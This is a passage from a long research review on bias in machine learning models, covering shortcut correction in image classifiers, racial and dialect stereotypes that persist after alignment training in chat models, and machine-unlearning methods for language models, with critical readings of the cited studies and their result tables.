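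In a harder test, 99.5 per cent of the training examples of each digit had the same colour. The method raised accuracy from 38.6 to 71.7 per cent and lowered the measured bias from 0.59 to 0.30. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which most people with blond hair are women, accuracy in identifying hair colour rose from 47.4 to 87.2 per cent for the worst-performing group. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 94.9 to 93.4 per cent, while bias fell from 0.42 to 0.07. The correction took about three minutes, while the methods that retrained the network took between 7 and 19 hours.

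These are large gains for little work, but it is doubtful whether the fast version unlearns anything. It never estimates what the model would have been like without certain records. It uses new examples to push the model towards treating both members of a pair alike, which is closer to outweighing the association than to removing it. In the main experiments with deep networks, it also changed only the last layer, so any information about gender or colour in the earlier layers stayed there. The remaining bias of 0.30 on the digits shows that the shortcut still affected the answers.

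The method also depends on good pairs. No photographs show the same celebrity as both a man and a woman, so Chen and colleagues matched different people who shared other features. Aylapuram and colleagues compared several unlearning methods on CelebA but left this one out because they saw no simple way to construct the pairs. Pairs would be much easier to make for Waterbirds, since anyone can paste the same bird onto a second background.

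### Forgetting a whole class

The owner may also want a model to forget a whole class, such as every waterbird, and a shortcut makes this harder. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Waterbirds and two other datasets. These are BAR, in which actions usually take place in particular surroundings, and a biased version of NICO++, in which each kind of animal has a usual setting. The simplest method tested, NegGrad, reverses training on the forget set by changing the weights to increase the error.

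NegGrad raised the error quickly on atypical pictures of the class and much more slowly on typical ones. But Kwon and colleagues report that at one stage the error on the atypical pictures fell sharply and accuracy on them rose, although the model was supposed to be forgetting them. They attribute this to the model losing the background shortcut before it lost the birds, which made a waterbird in a forest easier to recognise. They call this shortcut unlearning. In support, they found that a linear probe for the background was much less accurate after unlearning than before.

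The typical pictures, not the shortcut, were therefore hard to forget. The model had learned these pictures most easily, and it still recognised many of them when the unlearning stopped. The table gives the percentage of test pictures from the forgotten class that each model still labelled correctly, so lower is better. The random-label method trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, while Bad Teaching and DELETE train it to answer differently from the original model on that set.

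| Method | Waterbirds, typical | Waterbirds, atypical | BAR, all | NICO++, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NegGrad | 45.2 | 1.8 | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Random labels | 18.7 | 0 | 36.4 | 25.6 |
| Bad Teaching | 89.2 | 22.9 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| DELETE | 17.5 | 0 | 34.4 | 23.0 |
| CUPID | 12.1 | 0 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

The Waterbirds results only partly fit the explanation. After NegGrad, the model recognised 45 per cent of the typical pictures and less than 2 per cent of the atypical ones. A classifier that had completely lost the shortcut should do about equally well on both. The rise on atypical pictures had therefore probably disappeared by the end on this dataset, and the background still made a difference. The probe is inconclusive because it was only linear. The 43-point gap is further evidence that approximate deletion can treat groups unequally, because full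 retraining leaves no gap.

CUPID, the last method in the table, is Kwon and colleagues' own. It tries to separate what the model knows about the class from what it knows about the background:

1. For each picture in the forget set, shift the model's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the error on that picture, and record the increase. Typical pictures tend to show a small increase and atypical ones a larger one. The 5 per cent with the largest increase stand in for pictures that the model recognises by the object itself.
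2. Score every weight by its size and by how sharply the error on those pictures curves when the weight changes. The top half of the weights count as the ones that recognise the object, and the rest as the ones that use the background.
3. Split the forgetting update in two. The part that points in the same direction as the update for the selected pictures goes to the first set of weights, and the remainder goes to the second.

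The method doesn't require labels showing which pictures have the wrong background, and the sorting in the first step is far from perfect. It still did much better than the alternatives on BAR, where the model recognised 3.8 per cent of the forgotten class, compared with 30.3 per cent for the best earlier method. However, the model's accuracy on the BAR classes it was supposed to keep was 88.2 per cent, below the 93.8 per cent of full retraining. On Waterbirds, the improvement over DELETE was small, from 8.7 to 6.0 per cent across both groups.

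CUPID makes the model forget the birds, but an owner who wants to correct the shortcut needs the model to keep recognising them. Running NegGrad until the background's influence has faded would be a poor substitute, because it also damages the model's ability to recognise the class. Veloso and Schütze had a similar problem when they switched off gender neurons in Llama.

### Retraining only the last layer

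The method that best corrects the shortcut itself removes almost nothing the network has learned. To test whether a biased network could recognise birds, Kirichenko and colleagues first trained one on the usual pictures and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its accuracy in the worse of the two classes was 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background reached 94 per cent. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

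They therefore replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of pictures with all four groups in equal numbers, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. That was slightly better than training on the equal-groups subset, and better than the 91.4 per cent of Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do as well as possible on its worst group. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background helps with most pictures when 95 per cent of them match.

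*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines why this works. Earlier research had found gains even when the pictures for the new layer seemed no better balanced than the training set, which suggested that retraining itself helped. Hill and colleagues found that the balance explains most of the effect. When the new pictures had the same mix of groups as the old ones, there was no improvement. Some methods that appeared to work without balanced data were giving extra weight to the rare groups. The owner therefore still needs some pictures of waterbirds on land, though far fewer than for retraining the whole network.

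*An Illusion of Unlearning?* treats a change to the last layer as fake unlearning, because the network could still represent the class it had supposedly forgotten. The same change is more defensible here, because a bird classifier can be allowed to tell water from land as long as this doesn't decide what it calls the bird. The new layer is trained from scratch on pictures in which the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so it has no old link between water and waterbirds to suppress. But the earlier layers still supply information about the background, so training another last layer on the original pictures would presumably bring the shortcut back. That would count against the method in a relearning test, but someone who only wants fair answers from the classifier in use could reasonably accept it.

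The method fails if the earlier layers don't pass on what the new layer needs, and Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features from every layer, which improved accuracy in the worst group on several standard datasets. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits the network directly and substantially reduces its reliance on the background in Waterbirds with only ten cleaned pictures.

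Some preferences are also encoded in layers before the last. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. When the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies by shape only 21.4 per cent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on pictures with the original textures removed, which raised the figure to 34.0 per cent. A network trained on such pictures from the start reached 81.4 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.3 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent for the network with the new last layer and 76.0 per cent for the original.

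## Racial stereotypes in chat models after alignment training

Retraining the last layer made the bird classifier rely less on backgrounds, although its earlier layers still detected them. Chat models go through something similar on a much larger scale, learning most of their associations by predicting text before they undergo alignment training. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves in place the biased association, which continues to drive its decisions. (Lehr owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models.) Experiments on race show clearly that a model can pass one test of bias and fail another, but it is less clear that the failures reveal a prejudice that alignment training has hidden.

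### How alignment training changes answers

In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The chat model then practises on many prompts, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. Most versions also penalise the chat model for moving far from the original model, so that it doesn't lose its fluency. With this penalty, the ideal result for any two answers to the same prompt is

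new odds = old odds × e^((r₁ − r₂) / β)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives nine stereotyped answers for every neutral one. If the reward term is 1/81, the odds change from 9 to 1 in favour of the stereotype to 9 to 1 against it. But on a prompt where the reward model scores both answers equally, the term is 1 and the odds stay where they were. The old odds remain part of the calculation, much as the counting program kept its counts when its owner added a coin toss.

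Real training only approximates this result. All prompts use the same weights, so a change learned on some prompts often spreads to others, and only experiments can show how far. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) expects the result to be fragile, because the training changes responses to only a certain range of inputs. She also doubts that developers could remove unwanted associations everywhere without damaging others. For example, a model should probably keep associating yoga with women more than with men.

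### The same tweet in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) was the first large demonstration of such a gap. The study paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into a prompt about what a person who says this tends to be like, and measured how likely the model was to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The results were broadly the same with unpaired tweets, in which speakers of the two dialects wrote about different things.

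Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to describe ethnic groups. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African American English were more negative than those in any of the human studies, and closest to those of 1933. But when the prompt named African Americans, four of the five models produced adjectives more positive than people had given in any of the studies. GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" when the prompt named the group, but "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" when it only showed the dialect.

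African American English also affected the models' decisions. They linked its speakers less with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and more with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for Standard American English. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not explain the stereotypes.

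Hofmann and colleagues call this dialect prejudice: a way of speaking triggers negative judgments about the speaker. The result is inconclusive by Allport's test because the imaginary trials supplied no new knowledge. A model that convicts speakers of the dialect more often when its only evidence is a tweet might stop doing so when the prompt contains an alibi. That could be one reason Young and Matthews, whose prompts described each patient's condition, found no racial differences in pain treatment.

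The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, to see what alignment training had contributed. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of adjectives about African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the average for adjectives about speakers of the dialect hardly moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. (The published article omits the minus sign from −0.22, but its test statistic fits the negative figure.) The comparison is suggestive rather than controlled, because the two commercial models may differ in more than human feedback.

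Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface and leaves it unaffected at a deeper level. But their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model had one association with the dialect and another with the term "African American", and the training addressed only the second. They note that the common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If this explanation is right, the training missed the stereotype about the dialect rather than hiding it, and may really have weakened the link between "African American" and "lazy".

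Alignment training could make chat models treat African American English worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored texts in the dialect lower than other texts, and were about 4 per cent less accurate on the dialect texts on average. A chat model trained with such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect, and perhaps to treat it as inferior.

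If the training simply missed the dialect, adding the right examples should help. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tried this with the same pairs of tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They first had three alignment-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the tweets in African American English worse, and the difference grew when they rated both versions side by side.

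The researchers then trained models to give each tweet the same score as its translation. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the difference on some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, as in training, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it compared two. Telling the models in the prompt to avoid bias also helped in most cases, but the effect varied from run to run.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the ratings worse, which they describe as contrary to Hofmann's results. But the two tests differed somewhat. Hofmann's prompts asked about African Americans as people, while Kondapally's asked for a rating of a tweet and labelled its dialect. A model may have learned to speak well of a group without learning anything about how to rate tweets in that group's dialect.

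### Sorting words and choosing candidates

The dialect test requires the probabilities of particular words, which companies often don't reveal. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, devised a test that needs only the model's answers. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test for people. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "salary" and tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. For a stereotype that links women with the home and men with work, the score is

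(share of home words given to Julia) + (share of work words given to Ben) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. In one example about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

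Tests like this are called implicit because they can reveal a stereotype without asking about it, while explicit tests ask about the groups directly. GPT-4 did well on explicit tests. When a question gave too little information to tell whether a Black or a white person was at fault, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. On the implicit test, the eight models that Bai and colleagues studied, all trained with human feedback, showed bias on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The words "black" and "white" produced the strongest racial bias. Names of African and Arab origin produced less, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

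The researchers also gave the models decisions to make. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. The models refused to make about 20 per cent of these decisions but never refused to sort words.

Bai and colleagues report that a one-point rise in GPT-4's word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. They put the word-sorting and decision tasks in one prompt, so some of the correlation may come from GPT-4 staying consistent with the list it had just written. They also acknowledge that the decisions closely resembled the word lists, so the result doesn't show how well the score would predict ordinary hiring decisions.

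GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. It agreed in 91 per cent of cases that a female student should study science and in 100 per cent that she should study humanities, a much smaller difference than in the paired decisions. Kondapally and colleagues later found the same pattern with dialects. In a choice between two people, even a slight preference decides who is chosen, and employers often have to make such choices.

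### When "black" is read as a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training to find out why a model can pass explicit tests and fail implicit ones. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs, each with an implicit and an explicit version. An implicit prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The explicit version asked how far the model agreed that black was more related to one word and white to the other. Other prompts contrasted pleasant words with unpleasant ones, or guilt with innocence.

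On the explicit prompts, the share of answers biased against "black" fell from 49.6 per cent in the original model to 8.1 per cent in the aligned one. On the implicit prompts, where 50 per cent is neutral, the share rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. It was almost the same, 93.6 per cent, when the prompt told the aligned model to treat the words purely as colours. But when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it dropped to 38.5 per cent, so the model gave the negative word to the white name in most answers.

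These figures suggested that the aligned model read "black" and "white" as colours. To check, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on an implicit prompt and save its internal values for "black" or "white".
2. Give it a second prompt, which asks whether a placeholder refers to race or colour, and replace the placeholder's internal values with the saved ones.
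3. Measure how much the replacement raises the probability of "color", and subtract the rise for "race".

A positive score means that the saved values carry more information about colour than about race. The aligned model scored 0.19 on the ordinary prompts, the same as on those that called the words colours, and −0.35 on those with names. It could therefore represent race, but did not do so for "black" and "white" in a word list. The original model scored between −0.02 and −0.04 in all three cases. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that it represented both meanings. But its scores were nearly the same for names such as DeShawn as for words that the prompt had called colours, so the test may have worked badly on a model that had not been trained to answer questions.

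Their explanation is that alignment training teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when it recognises that race is involved. If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, it has no cue to avoid them. If this is right, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. The researchers tried two ways of making the aligned 8B model do this.

In the first experiment, they replaced the internal values for "black" and "white" with values from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The change worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. In the second experiment, they trained a small addition to the weights on 431 examples in which an ambiguous sentence about black and white received a reply about race. Stereotyped answers fell to 42.4 per cent. Bias on explicit prompts also fell, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent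 when only the early layers were trained. Training all the layers reduced it to 0.5 per cent, but the model then failed to choose an answer in 16.8 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent.

This counts against the claim that correction requires removal. The answers improved because the model had more information about race, and nobody removed the link between "black" and "grenade". Sun and colleagues present their method as an alternative to unlearning, and describe the model as detecting the bias and then suppressing it. Deleting information about race, as LEACE deletes information about gender, might have made the answers worse. But suppression that depends on detecting race will fail whenever the model doesn't detect it, as a defender of the claim would predict.

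The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than it looks from the figures. The 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of the explicit prompts before the intervention, so it had no reliable caution about race for the researchers to trigger. The 431 examples also covered more than the meaning of two words. One reply explained that Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias, and a model trained on many such replies might avoid stereotypes for that reason alone. The first intervention has fewer such confounds, but its effect was smaller.

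The words are also ambiguous. If the aligned model reads "black" as a colour, it may link the word with "tragic" because English speakers talk of black moods and black days, and with "revolver" because many guns are black. Neither association is a belief about Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the intention, which is a reasonable standard for text that people will read. But under that standard, the rise from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent doesn't show that alignment training strengthened a prejudice about people, and the results for names, which are hard to mistake for colours, suggest that it didn't.

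### What a word-association score measures

A high score does not necessarily mean a strong association. Sun and colleagues had the models always give their most probable answer, so a model that slightly preferred the stereotyped answer on every prompt would score 100 per cent. Alignment training also makes models better at following instructions, so a model that had learned to sort words more consistently could move from 64.1 towards 100 per cent even if the association had not changed.

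The same problem affects comparisons between large and small models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical stereotypes, found an average word score of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat, 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers suggest that more capable models may learn deeper stereotypes, but a model that sorted words at random would also score close to zero.

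Psychologists have a related dispute about what the human test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes growing support for the view that it mainly reflects which ideas people have often encountered together, not what they privately believe. Language models learn from this kind of regularity, so a word score may show that a model knows which words go together, which it must know to write normal English.

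Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning before answering changes the scores. They used 15 stereotypes from Bai's work and ran each test 50 times. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 without reasoning to 0.18 with it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. Reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored about 0.5 either way, or to Llama 3.3 70B, which stayed at 0.46.

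Claude's scores are the clearest evidence in this research that a model can score low without its learned associations having been removed. Claude has the same weights in both modes, so whatever produced the score of 0.59 in one mode was still in the model when it scored 0.18 in the other. Comparing o3 with GPT-4.1 can't show this, because they are different models.

A second experiment used words that aren't about people. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral in themselves, but "cause" often appears with bad things, such as damage, and "restore" with good ones, such as peace. The models linked "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this. If reasoning weakened word associations in general, the scores for these words should have fallen too. Apsel and Jones think reasoning more likely draws on values from alignment training, which covers social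 stereotypes but not the word "cause".

Reasoning helped least with stereotypes about skin tone, where the words included "dark" and "light", and most with stereotypes linking race with guilt. This fits Sun's explanation, since "dark" has many meanings unrelated to people, while "guilty" next to "Black" is hard to misread. Apsel and Jones caution that the reasoning models may merely have learned to do better on this kind of task.

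Hullman argues more generally that nobody has agreed on which prompts a test should sample, so a researcher who looks long enough can usually find some that produce a large effect. She suggests giving more weight to tasks that people often use models for, such as ranking job applications, and comparing the model with whoever would otherwise do the task. Bai and colleagues partly agree, since they treat results from the word test as a first sign of a problem that needs investigation. They also don't want every score to be zero, because a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

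### An audit of seven models

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about recent models, that alignment training suppresses bias on explicit tests but leaves it intact on implicit ones. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products. They tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, religion and caste. For example, a model may refuse to choose when asked whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (a member of a caste that higher castes treated as untouchable) should lead a temple committee, but it picks "Brahmin" when asked to fill the blank in a sentence about a person whom others considered pure and sacred.

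The paper's own figures don't fit well with this. Each task's score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotyped choice, so 0.5 is neutral. The average was 0.98 on the explicit task of choosing between two people and 0.82 on the implicit task of completing a sentence. In four of the seven models, the average was higher across explicit tasks than across implicit ones. The table shows two of the models.

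| Task | Type | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two people | Explicit | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Pick the more plausible sentence | Explicit | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Fill in a blank | Implicit | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Continue a story | Implicit | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Assign two people to two jobs | Implicit | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The scores vary as much within each type of task as between the two types. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotype almost every time when it filled in blanks but only 7 per cent of the time when it assigned jobs, which would be hard to explain if implicit tasks revealed a single underlying association.

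Kumar and colleagues reply in effect that the suppression shows up as refusals, which the scores leave out. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9 per cent of the choices between people and 1.6 per cent of the sentences. If those refusals count as unbiased answers, its scores become about 0.77 and 0.56, and the explicit task still looks more biased. However, the researchers scored answers to only 1,227 of that task's 2,478 prompts, and refusals account for only some of the rest. If every prompt without a scored answer counts as unbiased, the explicit task looks slightly less biased, at 0.50 against 0.56. The thesis therefore depends on what happened to the unscored prompts.

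Some of the implicit tasks also prompt the model for answers that are then scored as biased. In the job task, the model was told to go by "common societal perceptions", and in the fill-in-the-blank questions it was told to pick the most logical choice. People did traditionally consider Brahmins pure, so "Brahmin" is the correct answer to a question about how others saw them, and a model can know this without being prejudiced, just as a historian of caste can.

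The refusals provide better evidence of suppression. When models filled in blanks about race, they refused 13.6 per cent of prompts with negative descriptions and only 3.4 per cent of those with positive ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7 and 1.0 per cent. When they answered, they nearly always made the stereotyped choice in both cases. One would expect this pattern if alignment training had taught the models to avoid insults without changing which group they linked with which description. Positive stereotypes can still express prejudice, since linking only Brahmins with purity implies that other castes are less pure.

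Kumar and colleagues also report more stereotyping on subjects with few published tests. Caste, which has one test, averaged 0.73, while race, which has seven, averaged 0.61. But the pattern is inconsistent, since gender, with eight tests, scored about the same as geography, with one. The pattern would make sense if developers mostly corrected the biases they expected others to measure, as seems to have happened with race and dialect.

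The audit tested the seven models only after alignment training, so it can't show what that training changed. Sun and colleagues could compare Llama 3 before and after alignment training because Meta released both versions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want companies to give independent auditors access to copies of their models from each stage of training, which would allow the same comparison for commercial models. They believe that the biased associations survive alignment training, and they think it unrealistic to expect any simple method to eradicate them. Instead, they propose a public register of each model's biases and limits on the use of badly biased models in high-stakes decisions.

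## Unlearning stereotypes in language models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that any simple method can eradicate a language model's biased associations, but several research groups have tried to do so with machine unlearning. Their methods train the model to give stereotyped sentences lower probabilities, rather than rewarding answers that people prefer. On the most common benchmark, a method from 2025 brings the average score almost exactly to neutral. The benchmark only compares the probabilities of sentences, so this score is weaker evidence of removal than it may seem.

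These methods also don't remove anything from the training data. People wrote most of the stereotyped sentences in the forget set specifically for benchmarks, and the model may never have seen them in its main training. The forget set therefore contains examples of the stereotypes rather than the text the model learned them from.

### Making a sentence less likely

In *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with the sentence "The surgeon could not operate on ___ patient". The language model BERT fills the gap with "his", the stereotyped version, 92 per cent of the time and with "her", its counterpart, 7 per cent of the time.

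The simplest method is gradient ascent, which Kwon and colleagues tested on bird pictures under the name NegGrad. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the word in the text. Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. For "his", the loss starts at 0.08, when p is 0.92, and rises to 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. Its effect on the word's score also grows as p falls. A model computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities, and gradient ascent lowers the score of "his" in proportion to 1 − p, which rises from 0.08 at the start to 0.99 when p is 0.01.

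Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this push for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model soon produces gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the word and β is a setting. The effect is to multiply each step of gradient ascent by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β. With β at 1, the multiplier for "his" is 1 at the start, 0.67 when p has halved to 0.46, and 0.10 when p is down to 0.046. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. But NPO only slows the fall in p, and it doesn't aim for an even split either.

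Negative preference optimization (NPO) is named after direct preference optimization (DPO), an alignment method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. NPO uses only the rejected answers.

Most methods add a term to protect the model's other abilities. One option is ordinary training on the retain set. Another is a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

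sum over all possible next words of p × log(p/p₀)

The penalty is zero if the predictions have not changed. If the original model gave two words 50 per cent each and the new one gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the penalty is 0.37. It works much like the penalty in alignment training, but it directly protects only the kinds of sentences in the retain set.

### Subtracting a bias, or finding it

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, start by making a model worse. They train a copy on the unwanted kind of text and subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference is called a task vector, τ. They then move the original weights θ the opposite way:

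new θ = θ − λτ

If training on biased text raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.70, its entry in the task vector is 0.20. Subtracting that entry, scaled by λ = 0.6, from the original weight gives 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38.

They tried this on GPT-2 Large with toxic online comments. The share of the model's outputs that were toxic fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic text but raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model could no longer produce usable language.

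However, training on toxic comments teaches a model more than toxicity, and subtracting the vector removes some of what else it learned. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting plain task vectors did not reduce toxicity well in the larger LLaMA-2-7B without harming other abilities. The toxic vector overlapped with vectors from training on unrelated text, such as physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting only the part unique to the toxic vector worked better.

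The method of Yu and colleagues, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), tries to find the weights that separate "his" from "her" and to change only those:

1. For each word in the pair, compute the gradient of its probability, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that word more likely.
2. Divide the weights into small groups, about 114,000 of them in a BERT with 110 million weights. If a and b are a group's gradients for "his" and "her", compute their cosine similarity, (a·b) / (|a| × |b|).
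3. Take the k groups with the lowest similarity and subtract a small multiple of a from each, which makes "his" less likely. Leave all other weights alone.

Suppose one group of weights has gradients (1, 2) for "his" and (2, 4) for "her". These point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, and the same change to the weights makes both words more likely. One might expect this of weights that handle grammar. Another group has gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1), with a similarity of −0.8. Changing these weights mostly favours one word over the other, so PCGU would pick this group.

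### The first experiments

Most of these studies use StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a model a stereotyped, an opposite and a nonsensical version of each sentence. One example completes "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft", "determined" or "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than the opposite one, so 50 is neutral. The language score measures how often the model gives a meaningful version a higher probability than the nonsensical one.

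Yu and colleagues trained on 240 sentence pairs about occupations, changing only selected weights in each model. The stereotype score of one version of BERT fell from 56.9 to 53.4, and that of a related model, RoBERTa, from 62.5 to 57.0. Their language scores also fell, from 87.3 to 83.7 and from 91.7 to 83.9. Changing all of RoBERTa's weights lowered its stereotype score further, to 54.2, but reduced its language score to 68.3, so the selective method did limit the loss of language ability. On CrowS-Pairs, another benchmark of paired sentences, the selective method lowered BERT's score only from 55.1 to 54.8 and RoBERTa's from 59.3 to 58.4.

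*Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared PCGU, task vectors and DPO on larger models. It measured bias by testing whether a model predicted Reddit sentences about one group more easily than sentences about a contrasting group. The bias score is a t-value, the average difference divided by its statistical uncertainty, and lower is better. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 7B, including the percentage of correct answers on a trivia test.

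| Method | Bias score | Perplexity | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.17 | 8.79 | 62.0 |
| PCGU | 1.14 | 10.49 | 49.0 |
| Task vector | 5.34 | 9.47 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 5.17 | 8.88 | 60.9 |

PCGU has by far the lowest bias score, but it also did the most damage. In one sample, the model repeated that the government controls the means of production and then wrote "B B B", probably because the researchers had trained it on questions with the answers A and B. Damage may also lower a model's t-value without reducing its bias, because more erratic predictions increase the uncertainty, which shrinks the t-value even if the average difference stays the same. PCGU made the bias score slightly worse on all three OPT models, which are also from Meta. Task vectors clearly helped only one of the three. DPO helped all of them but raised perplexity by 12 to 16 per cent.

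The sample texts also show how hard it is to define unbiased output. When prompted to continue a sentence about socialism, the original LLaMA-2 generated text calling it a "100% evil ideology". After DPO, the model's output described socialism as a system committed to the well-being of all people. Dige and colleagues marked this as unbiased, but many readers would say it is biased in favor of socialism.

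### Separating bias from reasoning

Gradient ascent can reduce bias a great deal if nobody minds what else it destroys. Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*, tried to keep the model's reasoning intact with a method called selective disentanglement unlearning (SDU). They first train a copy of the model on biased answers and mark the weights with unusually large gradients. They then train the original on fair answers and measure the difference Δz between its internal activations on fair and biased data. Finally, they look for the change ΔK that minimises

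‖C m ΔK − Δz‖²

and add it to the marked weights only. Here m is the map of marked weights and C records how those weights vary together.

SDU was tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one example, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is that nobody can tell. The clear version adds the missing information. The table gives accuracy for Mistral-7B in per cent, with the average over six tests of reasoning and knowledge in the last column.

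| Method | Ambiguous | Clear | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0 | 42.7 | 52.6 |
| Training on fair answers only | 82.9 | 83.7 | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.6 | 88.8 | 35.1 |
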